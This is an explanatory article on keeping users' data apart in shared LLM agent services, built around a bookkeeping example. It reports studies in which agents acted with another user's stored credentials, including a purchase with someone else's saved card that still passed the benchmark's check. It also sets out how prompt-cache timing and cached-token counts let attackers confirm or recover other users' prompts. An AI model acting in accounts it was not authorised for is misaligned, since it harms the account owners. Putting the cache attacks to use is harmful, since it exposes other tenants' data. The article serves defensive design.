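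The researchers wrote 34 conventions that made sense for one user but would cause errors for another. They paired each convention with up to three related tasks that the agent could solve without it, and ran each pair three times. In one case, a user asked for the five most frequent lab tests and wanted microbiology cultures included. The next user also asked for the five most frequent lab tests and got a list that included cultures. In a Slack case, a user agreed with the agent that the #general channel was only for official announcements. When a later user wanted a survey posted in the channel with the most members, the agent posted it in #random instead of #general, which halved the survey's reach.

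The added convention changed the result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the data. Those rates do not show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose conventions that could do damage and tasks to which those conventions were relevant. The trials also used only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Yang and colleagues then added a cleaning step. Before the system saves a record, a language model rewrites it to remove personal preferences, local definitions and procedures. If the model cannot separate these from the useful content, the system saves nothing. The table compares the share of runs with a changed result before and after cleaning. MIMIC-III and eICU are the two sets of hospital records.

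| What the earlier user had specified | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a term | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| How to process results, such as rounding | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| A procedure to follow | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All conventions | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

Cleaning worked well in Slack, where the shared state is only conversation. In EHRAgent it removed the description of a convention but not the code that applied it. If Dana asks for totals in whole euros, this kind of cleaning would delete her request but leave the rounding command in the saved query. Omar's agent could then copy the query, and his totals would no longer match his bank statement. Copying seems to have been more common with MIMIC-III, because its 17 tables make a new query harder to write.

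A program could search saved code for rounding commands, but procedures are harder to remove because they determine the order of steps throughout the code, so there is no single line to delete.

Users may not notice these errors. On eICU, 98% of the failures without cleaning were wrong answers rather than missing ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents write new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing old code. The small amount of extra work is probably worthwhile for a bookkeeping service, where most queries are short.

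### Action in someone else's account

*Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would use another person's stored password. The experiments ran in AppWorld, a simulation of apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo with 99 users. The researchers saved each of the 763 successful logins from those users' histories as a note in a single store, then retrieved the five best-matching notes for each of 414 tasks.

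The retrieved notes included another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. This figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 combinations of note wording, query, search method and number of notes. Only a separate partition for each user eliminated the exposure.

Agents rarely used the other users' credentials they found in the notes. When the notes described earlier sessions, DeepSeek Flash never acted with another user's credential in 60 tasks. When the notes presented the credentials as facts about the current user, it did so in 3 of 60 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30. One probable reason for the low rates is that AppWorld lets an agent look up the current user's own password.

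The researchers next tested a situation where misuse was likely. They started with a memory of the user's own credentials, replaced the credential for a required app with another user's valid one, and varied the wording. A "record" listed an app, username and password under a heading that suggested logging in directly. A "session note" described an earlier login in a sentence. Each model attempted 35 tasks per wording, and the table shows how often it acted in the other user's account.

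| Model | Record, no owner | Record, owner tag at the end | Session note, no owner | Session note, owner named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

With unlabelled records, every model misused the other person's credential in at least 80% of its 35 runs and changed that person's account in 4 to 15 of them. Because the heading described the credentials as the user's own, the agents were arguably following instructions, as So and colleagues acknowledge. When memory also contained the user's own credential, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 0 for Sonnet.

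Ordinary success tests can miss this harm. In 29 runs, an agent used another person's account and still passed the benchmark's official check. One of these runs passed all nine tests even though DeepSeek ignored an owner tag, bought earbuds with another user's saved card, and had them shipped to her address.

### From exposure to harm

So and colleagues separate three events. In event E, another user's credential enters the context. In event B, the agent acts with it. In event S, the other user's account changes. The probability of harm is

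$$\Pr[S] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[B \mid E] \times \Pr[S \mid B]$$

Take Claude Sonnet 5 with session notes that don't name the owner. Every run in this test exposed a credential, so the first factor is 1. The agent used the credential in 20 of 35 runs and changed the other account in 12 of those 20:

$$1 \times \frac{20}{35} \times \frac{12}{20} = \frac{12}{35} \approx 34\%$$

When the owner was named, the agent misused the credential once and changed the account that time, so the result is 1 in 35, or about 3%. Giving each user a separate partition makes the first factor zero, so the product is zero whatever the other two factors are.

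The 84.7% from the first experiment should not be combined with the misuse rates from the second, because most agents in the first could easily find the right password and ignored the wrong ones, while agents in the second had only a wrong one. The formula also assumes that an account changes only through its owner's login, which is not true in apps where users can edit shared data. It undercounts harm as well, because it misses misuse that leaves the account unchanged, such as reading someone's email, which was most of the misuse in Gmail.

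### Naming the owner

Session notes with and without the owner's name were otherwise identical, so comparing them isolates the effect of the name. Across both groups of tasks, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. Four models accounted for 91 of the 92 cases. The other three rarely acted on session notes even without a name, so their results provide little evidence about whether naming the owner helps.

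On 35 tasks where usernames were phone numbers, DeepSeek and Sonnet each misused unnamed notes 17 times and never misused named ones, so the agents were not simply matching names with email addresses. In records, DeepSeek had 4 misuses and Sonnet had 3 when an owner field started the line, compared with 23 and 28 when a tag ended it. A general instruction to use only the requester's credentials was less effective than the starting owner field, reducing misuse from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet.

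Naming the wrong owner restored much of the danger. When every session note named the current user as its owner, DeepSeek used the other person's credential in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. When the false name was in a field at the start of a record, DeepSeek did so in 32 runs and Sonnet in 30. Application code should therefore take the owner from the verified sign-in when it writes the note. Working out the owner later is unreliable. A language model with a list of all users identified the owner of 69% of the notes that didn't name one, but it identified none of the owners whose username was a phone number.

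Even a correct name only influences the model's choice, so it cannot replace an access check. So et al. recommend using names in addition to separate partitions. They tested this in one simulated environment, mostly with notes built from templates. Notes that models write freely may be less consistent.

### Why passwords should not be in memory

A stored password undermines most of the controls described so far. If Omar's agent signs in to a bank with Dana's password, the bank treats the agent as Dana and applies none of the limits that a delegated token would impose.

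The passwords did not help the agents either. An agent gains little from a remembered password if it can get access another way. In AppWorld, DeepSeek solved 30 of 35 tasks without memory, 29 with accurate, labelled records of the user's own passwords, and 25 with session notes that named the owner.

Naming the owner in a note doesn't fully protect the password. In 3 of 105 runs with notes that named their owner, the agent tried the current user's username with the other person's password. The login failed, but the agent had sent the password to the service.

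Credentials belong in the vault or proxy described earlier, and memory should hold at most a note that Dana has connected her bank. Users will still type passwords into conversations, so the code that writes notes should discard anything that looks like a password.

Other sensitive values, such as account numbers, may be useful later. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) describes a memory that replaces such values with placeholders before storing a note for search. The system keeps the exact values in a protected store and asks for the user's consent before restoring them. If the user refuses, the agent works with the placeholders.

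### Partitions, owner labels and a reviewed common store

A partition is a part of a store that holds one user's or tenant's data and that the system searches separately. Application code selects it from the verified session:

```python
def recall(session, question):
    return memory.search(
        partition=(session.firm_id, session.user_id),
        query=question,
    )
```

The partition here depends on the firm as well as the user, for the same reason that Dana needs a separate session for each client. The service can keep her general preferences, such as her language, in a separate profile. Having Dana set these in a form is safer than relying on a model to identify which of her remarks contain no client information.

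With owner labels, all notes stay in one store, and ordinary code checks each label when the agent searches. Bhattarai and Vu propose mandatory labels that code checks before information moves, including when an agent saves it. Labels can express permissions that partitions can't, such as letting three colleagues read a note. But every search and lookup function has to check the labels and should treat any note without one as private.

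The search should also filter notes by owner before it picks the best matches. When So and colleagues retrieved notes first and then removed those attributed to other users, misuse disappeared, but 44 to 48 of the 60 tasks had no notes left.

A reviewed common store holds only notes that someone has approved for all users. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes rules for who may promote a private note to this store, what evidence they need and how the system records disagreement. It presents these rules as a design hypothesis. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) adds that users should consent before others benefit from their experience, and should be able to inspect and delete what the system learned from them. Its tests found little leakage, but it warns that this result does not justify sharing memory without access control and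 a privacy review.

| Design | What keeps notes apart | Where it can fail | What users can share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition per user and firm | Code opens only one partition | The session carries the wrong user or firm | Nothing |
| One store with owner labels | Code checks labels at every read | A route skips the check, or a label is wrong | Whatever the labels allow |
| Reviewed common store | A person approves each shared note | The reviewer misses private or local content | General knowledge |

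Reviewers need to look at code as well as text. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a workspace that saves settings and generated code but never conversations, which keeps much private talk out of the store. However, the results of Yang and colleagues suggest that the code could still contain one user's conventions, and a reviewer who can't see the conversation might not know why they are there.

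Merged notes are also hard to delete. Lin and colleagues describe a system that deletes every note derived from a deleted message. Deleting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the notes when each note summarised a whole session, but 3.8% when each covered four turns. A note that combines many users' sessions would have the same problem, although the memories in this study were not shared. Short notes with a single source are much easier to remove if a firm leaves the service.

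### Checking each note against current permissions

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, designed a shared memory that decides at each request which notes an agent may read. The system has a private and a shared tier, and it records which user, agents and data sources contributed to each note. An agent *a* working for user *u* at time *t* may read note *m* only if

$$A(m) \subseteq A(u,t) \quad \text{and} \quad R(m) \subseteq R(a,t)$$

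Here \(A(m)\) and \(R(m)\) are the agents and data sources used to create the note, \(A(u,t)\) is the set of agents the user may use, and \(R(a,t)\) is the set of sources the agent may read. Suppose a note in the shared tier draws on firm 217's invoices and a public tax guide. Omar's agent can read the guide but not the invoices, so he can't see the note. Dana's colleague may see it if the colleague's agent can read both. The rule uses current permissions, so if Dana loses access to the firm, she also loses access to the note at her next request.

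The rule works only if each agent has narrow access. If all users share one bookkeeping agent that can read all 400 firms' invoices, every note passes both tests. The agent in the formula must therefore be an instance with one user's permissions.

The second condition also fails to protect what Dana tells the agent in conversation. A note based only on her words has no data sources, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so the condition always holds. Only the step that decides whether to share the note, and in what form, can then protect it. Rezazadeh and colleagues used GPT-4o for this step in their experiments, to redact or rephrase notes before the system saved them. *AIM* (2026) also uses automatic classification to separate private from shared notes, although it enforces the resulting access limits in the search index. A classifier can make mistakes, so notes from conversation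 should stay private unless the user chooses to share them.

### What agents lose without shared learning

When each user has a separate memory partition, agents have to learn the same things repeatedly. If the invoice tool rejects a certain date format, the agents of all 10,000 users may each have to discover this through a failed call.

Rezazadeh and colleagues measured the benefit of sharing with five simulated users who asked questions about 609 news articles. Shared and separate memories gave similar accuracy, but sharing reduced the number of searches and other calls to data sources, even when the users' questions did not overlap. The test had no access limits, and news articles aren't private, so it shows this reduction under favourable conditions. *AIM* cites earlier work in which shared memory improved answers, so giving up sharing may do more harm on other tasks.

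In the bookkeeping service, much of the useful common knowledge is about tools and tax rules rather than clients. Developers can put a tool's accepted date format in its description, where every agent will see it without shared memory. They can find problems such as rejected date formats by counting failed calls by tool and error type, without reading anyone's conversations.

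## Leaks through the shared model: caches and trained weights

Separate memory partitions keep Dana's notes out of Omar's context, but both users' requests still go to the same model. Answering requests does not ordinarily change the model's weights, so the weights cannot carry anything from Dana's request to Omar's. Chat products seem to remember a conversation only because the application resends the earlier turns with each question.

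Data can still pass between users in two ways when the system works as designed. The server may store computations or finished answers and reuse them for later requests. A developer may also train the model on users' data, and every later request then uses weights that contain traces of it.

### How a prefix cache saves time

Before it generates anything, the model processes the whole context and stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. Each token's results depend only on that token and the ones before it. If Dana's and Omar's requests both begin with the service's 3,000 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions, the results for those tokens are identical. A prefix cache keeps them after Dana's request so that the server doesn't have to recompute them for Omar's. This shouldn't change his answer, but its first token arrives sooner.

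The match has to start at the first token, so two requests with different first words share nothing, even if the rest is identical. vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, stores the results in blocks, typically of 16 tokens. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the server labels each block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash, so the label identifies all the text through the end of that block. The 3,000 common tokens fill 187 blocks, with eight left over.

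In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) ran a small model on a single graphics processor. Reusing 1,024 tokens saved 68 milliseconds, and reusing 4,096 saved about 300.

### What the timing can reveal

Suppose a malicious user has a copy of a confidential contract and wants to know whether anyone else is working on it. He sends the contract to the model and measures the time to the first token. If the answer starts unusually quickly, someone whose requests share the cache has recently sent the same text, though he does not learn who.

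Recovering text that the attacker does not have is harder, because he has to guess it piece by piece, using the cache to check each guess before going on to the next. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SGLang, with Llama2-13B running on one processor. At the time, SGLang could serve requests with the longest cached match first, so the test used the order in which replies arrived, which is easier to read than small time differences.

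| What the attacker already knew | Prompts recovered wholly or partly | Average share of text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The template, but not what the user filled in | 99% | 99% |
| What the user filled in, but not the template | 98% | 91% |
| Neither | 95% | 81% |

The first row is the most worrying for a business application, where many prompts follow a fixed form. With 60 requests, an attacker recovered a user's gender, age, weight and height from a prompt that followed a fitness template. But these tests had only one other user sending prompts. In a separate test with more users, the attack worked well with up to about 200 users, who together sent less than one request a second. With more users than that, new requests pushed the target's text out of memory and the attacker recovered much less.

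### The 2025 audit of commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, checked whether commercial providers shared caches between customers. In September and October 2024, they sent prompts of 5,000 random letters to 17 providers. One account they controlled sent a prompt, and a second sent another that began with the same 4,750 letters. They compared 250 response times from such pairs with 250 from new prompts. To conclude that a cache was shared, they required a difference that had less than a one in 100 million probability of arising by chance.

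The researchers found caching at eight providers. At seven of them, at least one model used a cache shared by all customers. OpenAI was among the seven because of an embedding model, which converts text to numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within each customer organisation. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the problem, so the 2024 count may no longer be accurate.

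Gu and colleagues could not recover unknown prompts. They could not reliably detect a single additional matching token, and each guess they sent was also cached, so a repeated measurement could match their own earlier guess. On commercial services at that time, the practical risk was that someone who already had a text could confirm that it was in the cache.

### Tenants behind one provider account

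A model provider can separate its own customers, but it cannot tell which of a customer's clients a request serves. The bookkeeping service has one account with its provider, so all 400 firms may share one cache.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source gateways, which forward many customers' requests to model providers, with both OpenAI and Anthropic. With OpenAI, the provider reported 0 cached tokens when one customer sent a long random text, 1,408 when a second customer sent the same text, 1,408 when the first customer repeated it, and 0 when the second customer sent an unrelated text. The first 1,408 shows that the second customer's request reused computation from the first customer's, and the final 0 shows that unrelated text did not also produce a cache match. All five gateways allowed this reuse between customers with both providers when the customers shared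 a credential, and none gave each customer a separate credential by default.

Attackers don't need to time responses for this attack, because providers include the number of cached tokens in their replies for billing. On one commercial service, researchers used this count to recover eight consecutive words in 258 requests, but they had to choose each word from only four known candidates. With 2,048 candidates for each word, the same procedure would take 98,370 requests.

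Omar sees only what the bookkeeping application passes on to him, so it should leave out the token counts, although he can still measure the response time. It also helps if application code puts the firm's number straight after the common instructions. Omar's requests then always continue with "firm 218" and can never match the text after "firm 217" in Dana's. This protection disappears if he finds a way to send his own complete prompts through the same provider account.

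Sun and colleagues treat a secret marker in the prompt as a fallback for services that cannot separate the cache itself. Their markers typically took 17 to 24 tokens and sometimes confused the model. On one set of local tasks, scores fell from 100 out of 100 to 79 with one version of the marker and to 85 with another. A firm number that the agent needs anyway probably distracts the model less than a random string.

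### Why hiding cache hits does not work

A cache hit is a request that finds some of its text in the cache. Gu and colleagues suggested that a provider could delay hits until they look like misses and still save processing time. Sun and Xiao show that this still leaks information, because when the server skips part of one request, it starts the requests queued behind that one sooner. An attacker can place his own requests in the queue and time them. In Sun and Xiao's test, reusing 1,024 tokens for one request made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

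An attack's advantage is its rate of "cached" answers when the text is in the cache minus its rate when the text is not. Guessing scores 0, and a perfect attack scores 1. On a vLLM server running at up to half its capacity with realistic traffic, a single attempt scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. At three quarters of capacity, the score ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, partly because the server had already discarded the target text.

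Even an accurate test can mislead an attacker who tries many unlikely texts. Sun and Xiao calculate from the measured error rates that a positive result is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate text in 100 is in the cache. If only one in 1,000 is, that minimum drops to 14%. The attack also only confirms texts the attacker already has.

Adding random delays slows responses too much. To bring the attacker's advantage down to 0.1 on an idle server, the average delay had to be 9 to 16 times the time saved for each waiting request, so users would be better off without a cache.

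Sun and Xiao also prove a general limit. Suppose an attacker's advantage is at most \(\varepsilon\), and \(k\) other accounts have sent or hold some text. If a user's benefit is a quantity with a range of \(R\), sharing that text can change its average by at most

$$R \times k \times \varepsilon$$

For example, if response times differ by at most one second, one other account has sent the text, and \(\varepsilon\) is 0.01, the user gains at most 10 milliseconds on average. If \(\varepsilon\) is zero, the user gains nothing, and only the provider can keep the savings. The proof assumes that users stay within ordinary rate limits and that how they respond to the model's answers meets some conditions.

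Some designs share only part of the cache. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) uses a detector to decide which text is safe to share. If the detector wrongly clears a contract, an attacker can confirm that it was submitted as easily as if the whole cache were shared. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) proposes sharing only matches of several tokens at a time, which makes guessing harder but does not protect a whole document the attacker already has.

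### A separate cache for each tenant

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces the leak to cache labels computed from the text alone, with no reference to who sent it. The remedy is to add a salt, an extra value that changes the label. In vLLM the salt is an optional field called `cache_salt`. Application code can derive it from the verified session:

```python
salt = hmac.new(
    SECRET_KEY, f"{session.firm_id}:{session.user_id}".encode(), "sha256"
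).hexdigest()

request = {"messages": messages, "cache_salt": salt}
```

The `hmac` function combines the identity with a secret key, so nobody without the key can work out another user's salt. If Dana and Omar send identical text, vLLM now computes different labels and finds no match. Leaving out the user ID would let colleagues at one firm share a cache, which is reasonable if they all have the same rights. The server must reject or replace any salt that a client supplies.

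vLLM does not require a salt, so a request without one can match any other unsalted request. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) lists the timing leak as a vulnerability in vLLM. The choice of hash matters too. vLLM's default, SHA-256, makes it practically impossible for two different texts to get the same label. vLLM also offers a faster hash that is not cryptographically secure, and warns that a collision could leak private information between tenants.

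Commercial providers offer less control, as Sun and colleagues found in August 2026:

| Service | What gets a separate cache | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM on the developer's own servers | Any group with its own salt | None in practice |
| Anthropic's own service | A workspace, which is a subdivision of a customer's account | 1,000 per organisation by default |
| Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | An organisation | No separate caches for workspaces |
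| OpenAI | An organisation | Customers cannot simply buy more |

The workspace limit comes from Anthropic's current documentation. Sun and colleagues had reported a limit of 100, which would have been too low for the bookkeeping service's 400 firms. The service can now give each firm a workspace, though not each of its 10,000 users. OpenAI also accepts a value in each request that affects where it looks for cached text. Using a different value for each customer stopped the sharing in all three of the researchers' trials, but OpenAI documents the field as a way to route requests and does not promise that it controls access.

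### The savings lost on a 3,000-token prompt

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 prices per million tokens of $2 for ordinary input, $2.50 for writing to the cache for five minutes and $0.10 for reusing cached tokens. The 3,000 common tokens therefore cost $0.0060 per call without a cache, $0.0075 when the call writes them to the cache and $0.0003 when it reuses them.

Suppose each of the 10,000 users has one session per working day, 22 days a month, and the agent calls the model ten times per session with less than five minutes between calls. That makes 220,000 sessions a month.

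| Arrangement | Cost per session | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| One shared cache that never expires | 10 × $0.0003 = $0.0030 | $660 |
| Separate caches, empty at the start of each session | $0.0075 + 9 × $0.0003 = $0.0102 | $2,244 |
| No cache | 10 × $0.0060 = $0.0600 | $13,200 |

Separation costs an extra $1,584 a month, or about 16 cents per user, and keeps 87% of the saving. The extra cost should be a little lower if each firm has its own cache, because a colleague may already have filled it. Each pause of more than five minutes adds another $0.0072. The first call of a session also takes longer, by roughly 0.2 seconds if the model behaves like the one Sun and Xiao measured.

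How much a separate cache saves depends heavily on the number of calls per session. If a task needs only one call, writing to a separate cache costs more than not caching, so the application should turn caching off. This may explain why researchers disagree about how much of caching's benefit remains when users don't share a cache. *CachePrune* (2026) warns that limiting reuse to one user's session removes much of the benefit, while Gu and colleagues expected most of it to remain because different users rarely send the same long text. Agents do send the same long instructions for every user, but they also call the model many times in a session.

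In the table, separate caches cost 3.4 times as much as one shared cache. Sun and colleagues calculated a somewhat smaller increase, 2.29 to 3.14 times, by combining real chat conversations with the long instructions of public coding agents. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 3,000 conversations in their study averaged fewer than two requests each (5,713 in total). They also assumed that reused text costs a tenth of the ordinary price, whereas it costs a twentieth with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

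They also calculated that sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them would cost 1.7% to 2.5% more than full sharing. An attacker can still detect that someone has used the public part, but every user of the service already knows that. The boundary between public and private text must fall between cache blocks, since a block containing both would expose its private tokens. vLLM's salt does not support this arrangement because it changes the label of the first block, and therefore of every block after it. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes adding the salt at the end of the shared text instead.

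Services that run their own models also need memory for each copy of the common prompt. Wu and colleagues estimate about 1 MB per token, so one copy takes 3 GB, and copies for 20 firms would take 60 GB of a processor's 80 GB of memory. Many newer models store much less per token.

### Semantic caches

A semantic cache stores finished answers and returns one when a new question has a similar meaning. This saves more than a prefix cache because the model does not run at all, but it can also give one user another's data directly:

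1. Dana asks how much firm 217 spent on paper in November, using the words "How much did we spend on paper in November?" Her agent queries the database and answers "€14,200, nearly all from Hale Paper."
2. The application saves the question and answer.
3. Omar asks, "What was our paper spending in November?" The application finds Dana's question, which has almost the same meaning.
4. It returns her answer. Omar learns firm 217's spending and mistakes it for his own firm's.

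Omar's agent never called the tool server, so his token and the database filter made no difference. The cache needs to search only among answers that the current user could have received:

```python
def cached_answer(session, question):
    rights = current_permissions(session.user_id, session.firm_id)
    return answers.search(
        partition=fingerprint(session.firm_id, rights),
        question=question,
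    )
```

Dividing the cache only by firm number is not enough. If the payroll manager at Omar's firm asks about total staff costs, the cache could later give Omar the figure. The code also has to look up the user's rights on each request, so that a cached answer becomes unavailable as soon as the user loses permission to see the data behind it.

Returning a cached answer to a user with more rights than the original user can produce errors. If Omar asks for total spending, his answer leaves out payroll, so the payroll manager would get a total that is too low. Requiring identical rights is simpler. But when individual documents have their own permissions, so many users may have a unique set of rights that the cache rarely finds a match and is hardly worth keeping. The application also has to discard cached answers when the data changes.

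A cache shared by all users can work for general questions, such as the VAT rate on printed books, if the developers write or review the answers. Saving the model's answers automatically is riskier, because a user may include private details in a question and the answer may repeat them. A malicious user could also ask a misleading question to plant a wrong answer in the cache for others.

Semantic caches leak through timing as well. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes successful attacks on both kinds of cache in open-source software. Searching separate partitions also removes this leak, because another firm's question can no longer produce a fast answer.

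### Records learned in training

Cached data is short-lived. Anthropic's cache entries expire by default five minutes after their last use. But a record that enters the weights stays there as long as the model is in service.

Suppose the bookkeeping service trains its model on all 400 firms' invoices to make it better at sorting expenses. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model so that it predicts the invoices more accurately. Invoices from many firms affect the same numbers, so no part of the model can be labeled with a single firm's ID for a filter to check. If Omar asks what firm 217 pays for paper, the model may give the correct price without reading any document. A filter on its answers could block a known bank account number, but it could not determine whether a price came from Omar's own records, from training or from a guess.

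*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li et al., 2025) reviews attacks that recover training data. Researchers have extracted large amounts of text from GPT-2 by repeatedly prompting it, and other language models have output people's names, addresses and phone numbers. Another attack, membership inference, tests whether a particular record was in the training data. In careful tests on large models' original training data, it mostly did no better than guessing, partly because models are usually trained on each text only once. A bookkeeping service would use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller collection, often with several passes over the same records. Membership inference works much better after fine-tuning.

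Deleting firm 217's invoices from the training files does not change the trained weights. Retraining without them removes their influence, but the service would have to do this whenever a firm left. Other methods are meant to remove the influence of selected records from an existing model. Their results are difficult to verify, because a record that doesn't appear in answers to one set of questions may still appear in answers to another.

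Differential privacy limits the influence of each record by adding noise during training. For two sets of training data \(D\) and \(D'\) that differ in one record, and any set \(S\) of possible trained models, it guarantees

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

where \(M\) is the training procedure and small values of \(\varepsilon\) and \(\delta\) mean stronger protection. Du and colleagues note that this can make the model less useful. For tenants there is a further problem. A guarantee for one invoice weakens with every additional invoice, so it means almost nothing for a firm with 50,000 of them. Protecting the whole firm would require treating all its data as one record. With only 400 firms, the necessary noise would probably remove much of what the model could learn.

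### Training without mixing tenants

The simplest solution is to avoid training on users' data. The model can still read a firm's invoices in its context, where permission checks work and an invoice can be deleted by removing its database row. Developers can improve how the model sorts expenses by training it on invented invoices and public tax guides. They should also check that their contract with the model provider does not allow the provider to train on their requests.

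If a firm wants a model that has learned from its records, the service can train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leave the shared model unchanged. A common method, LoRA, replaces a table of weights \(W\) with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where \(B\) and \(A\) are much smaller tables. If \(W\) has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With \(B\) eight columns wide and \(A\) eight rows high, the two together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Adapters for all 400 firms would therefore need about 1.6 times the space of \(W\), compared with 400 times for complete copies.

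Application code chooses the adapter from the verified session, just as it chooses a memory partition. When a firm leaves, the service deletes its adapter and any backups. vLLM includes the adapter's ID in its cache labels, so it does not reuse computations made with another firm's adapter. Firms with different adapters therefore cannot share the cached common prompt.

An adapter shared across a firm does not enforce different permissions for different employees. If the training data includes payroll, Omar may be able to extract salaries from the adapter. Du and colleagues cite evidence that LoRA leaks less about its training data than full fine-tuning, but they warn that stronger attacks may remove this advantage. Only people with permission to read all of an adapter's training data should therefore be able to use it.

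Research on permissioned models extends this idea to groups within an organisation. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) divides documents into groups, trains an adapter on each and combines only the adapters that the current user may access. To delete a document, the service retrains one adapter instead of the whole model. The experiments supported this approach to access control and deletion, and the model could learn from new groups without forgetting earlier ones.

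*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) also uses adapters, and proposes a way to measure whether the permissions work. The measure compares the model's performance on data the user is allowed to access with its performance on data the user is not. Tests on five public datasets showed the intended gap. But a large average gap does not prove that no individual record leaks, and public datasets on different subjects are easier to tell apart than the invoices of 400 similar firms.

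| Approach | Control for each request | Deleting a record | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on user data | Ordinary permission checks | Delete the row | Longer prompts |
| One adapter per firm | Application code picks the firm | Retrain that firm's adapter | 400 adapters to maintain |
| One adapter per permission group | Application code picks the permitted groups | Retrain that group's adapter | More adapters, and combining them |
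| One model trained on all firms' data | None that is reliable | Retrain the model | Leaks between firms |

Combining adapters becomes difficult when permissions overlap. Dana's twelve clients could form 4,095 combinations. Training an adapter for each is impractical, and merging separately trained adapters may give worse answers. Permissions also change too often to retrain a model each time. If Omar's firm restricts a contract today, an adapter trained on it yesterday still contains what it learned, but a search of the firm's documents can exclude the contract from the next request.

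## Filtering a shared retrieval index by permission

Ordinary search methods don't check permissions, so a document search can return a restricted contract unless something else does the check. To build a retrieval index, an indexing program splits each document into passages and converts each passage to a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When Dana asks what Hale Paper charges firm 217 for late payment, the application converts her question in the same way and fetches the passages with the nearest vectors. The nearest passage may belong to another firm, and keyword search has the same problem.

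Arceo and Narsing write the condition for secure retrieval as

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \ \wedge\ P(u, d) = \text{permit}\}$$

where \(D\) is the set of all passages, \(q\) the question, \(\theta\) a minimum relevance and \(P(u,d)\) the decision of the access policy for user \(u\) and passage \(d\). A passage must pass both tests, so a high relevance score cannot make up for a refusal. In Dana's case the policy should use the scope of her session, not her whole entitlement.

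The policy works best as a fixed rule. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, describes a learned filter that inferred each user's role and scored 0.89 on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken blocks. A simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

### A passage from upload to context

Suppose a manager at firm 217 uploads the Hale Paper contract to a folder called Contracts.

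1. Application code takes the firm number from the manager's session and ignores any firm named in the document.
2. The indexing program works out who may read the file, including rights that come from the folder.
3. It splits the contract into passages and copies the firm number and access list to each one.
4. Dana asks her question. The search server verifies her token, looks up her groups and builds a filter.
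5. The index returns the best five passages that pass the filter.
6. If another system controls access to the contract, the server asks that system whether Dana may still open it.
7. The server adds the remaining passages to the agent's context.

One stored passage might look like this, apart from its vector:

```json
{
  "text": "Invoices paid after 30 days incur a charge of 2%.",
  "document": "hale-paper-contract",
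  "firm": "217",
  "allowed_groups": ["accounts", "management"]
}
```

The label names groups, so when Dana is dismissed, only the record of who works for the firm has to change. If the label named her, the service would have to update the label on every passage she could read. Microsoft's *Use an ADLS Gen2 indexer to ingest permission metadata* recommends groups for much the same reason. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026), an account of a customer project, also recommends permanent user IDs over email addresses, which can change.

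The indexing program has to read everything it indexes, so anyone who compromised its account could read all of that material. In the customer project, administrators granted the account access to SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage system, site by site. The index needs the same protection as the documents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites researchers who recovered most of a text from its vector. The agent should therefore have a search function but no credential for the index.

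### Filtering before, during or after the search

Comparing a question with millions of vectors takes time, so many indexes use an approximate search. A common design links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows those links towards the question. Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, distinguish three points at which a filter can apply:

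| Filter applies | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | The database identifies the permitted passages first | Searching a long permitted list can be slow |
| During the search | The database checks each passage as it reaches it | Few links may connect the permitted passages |
| After the search | The database or application discards forbidden results | Too few results may remain |

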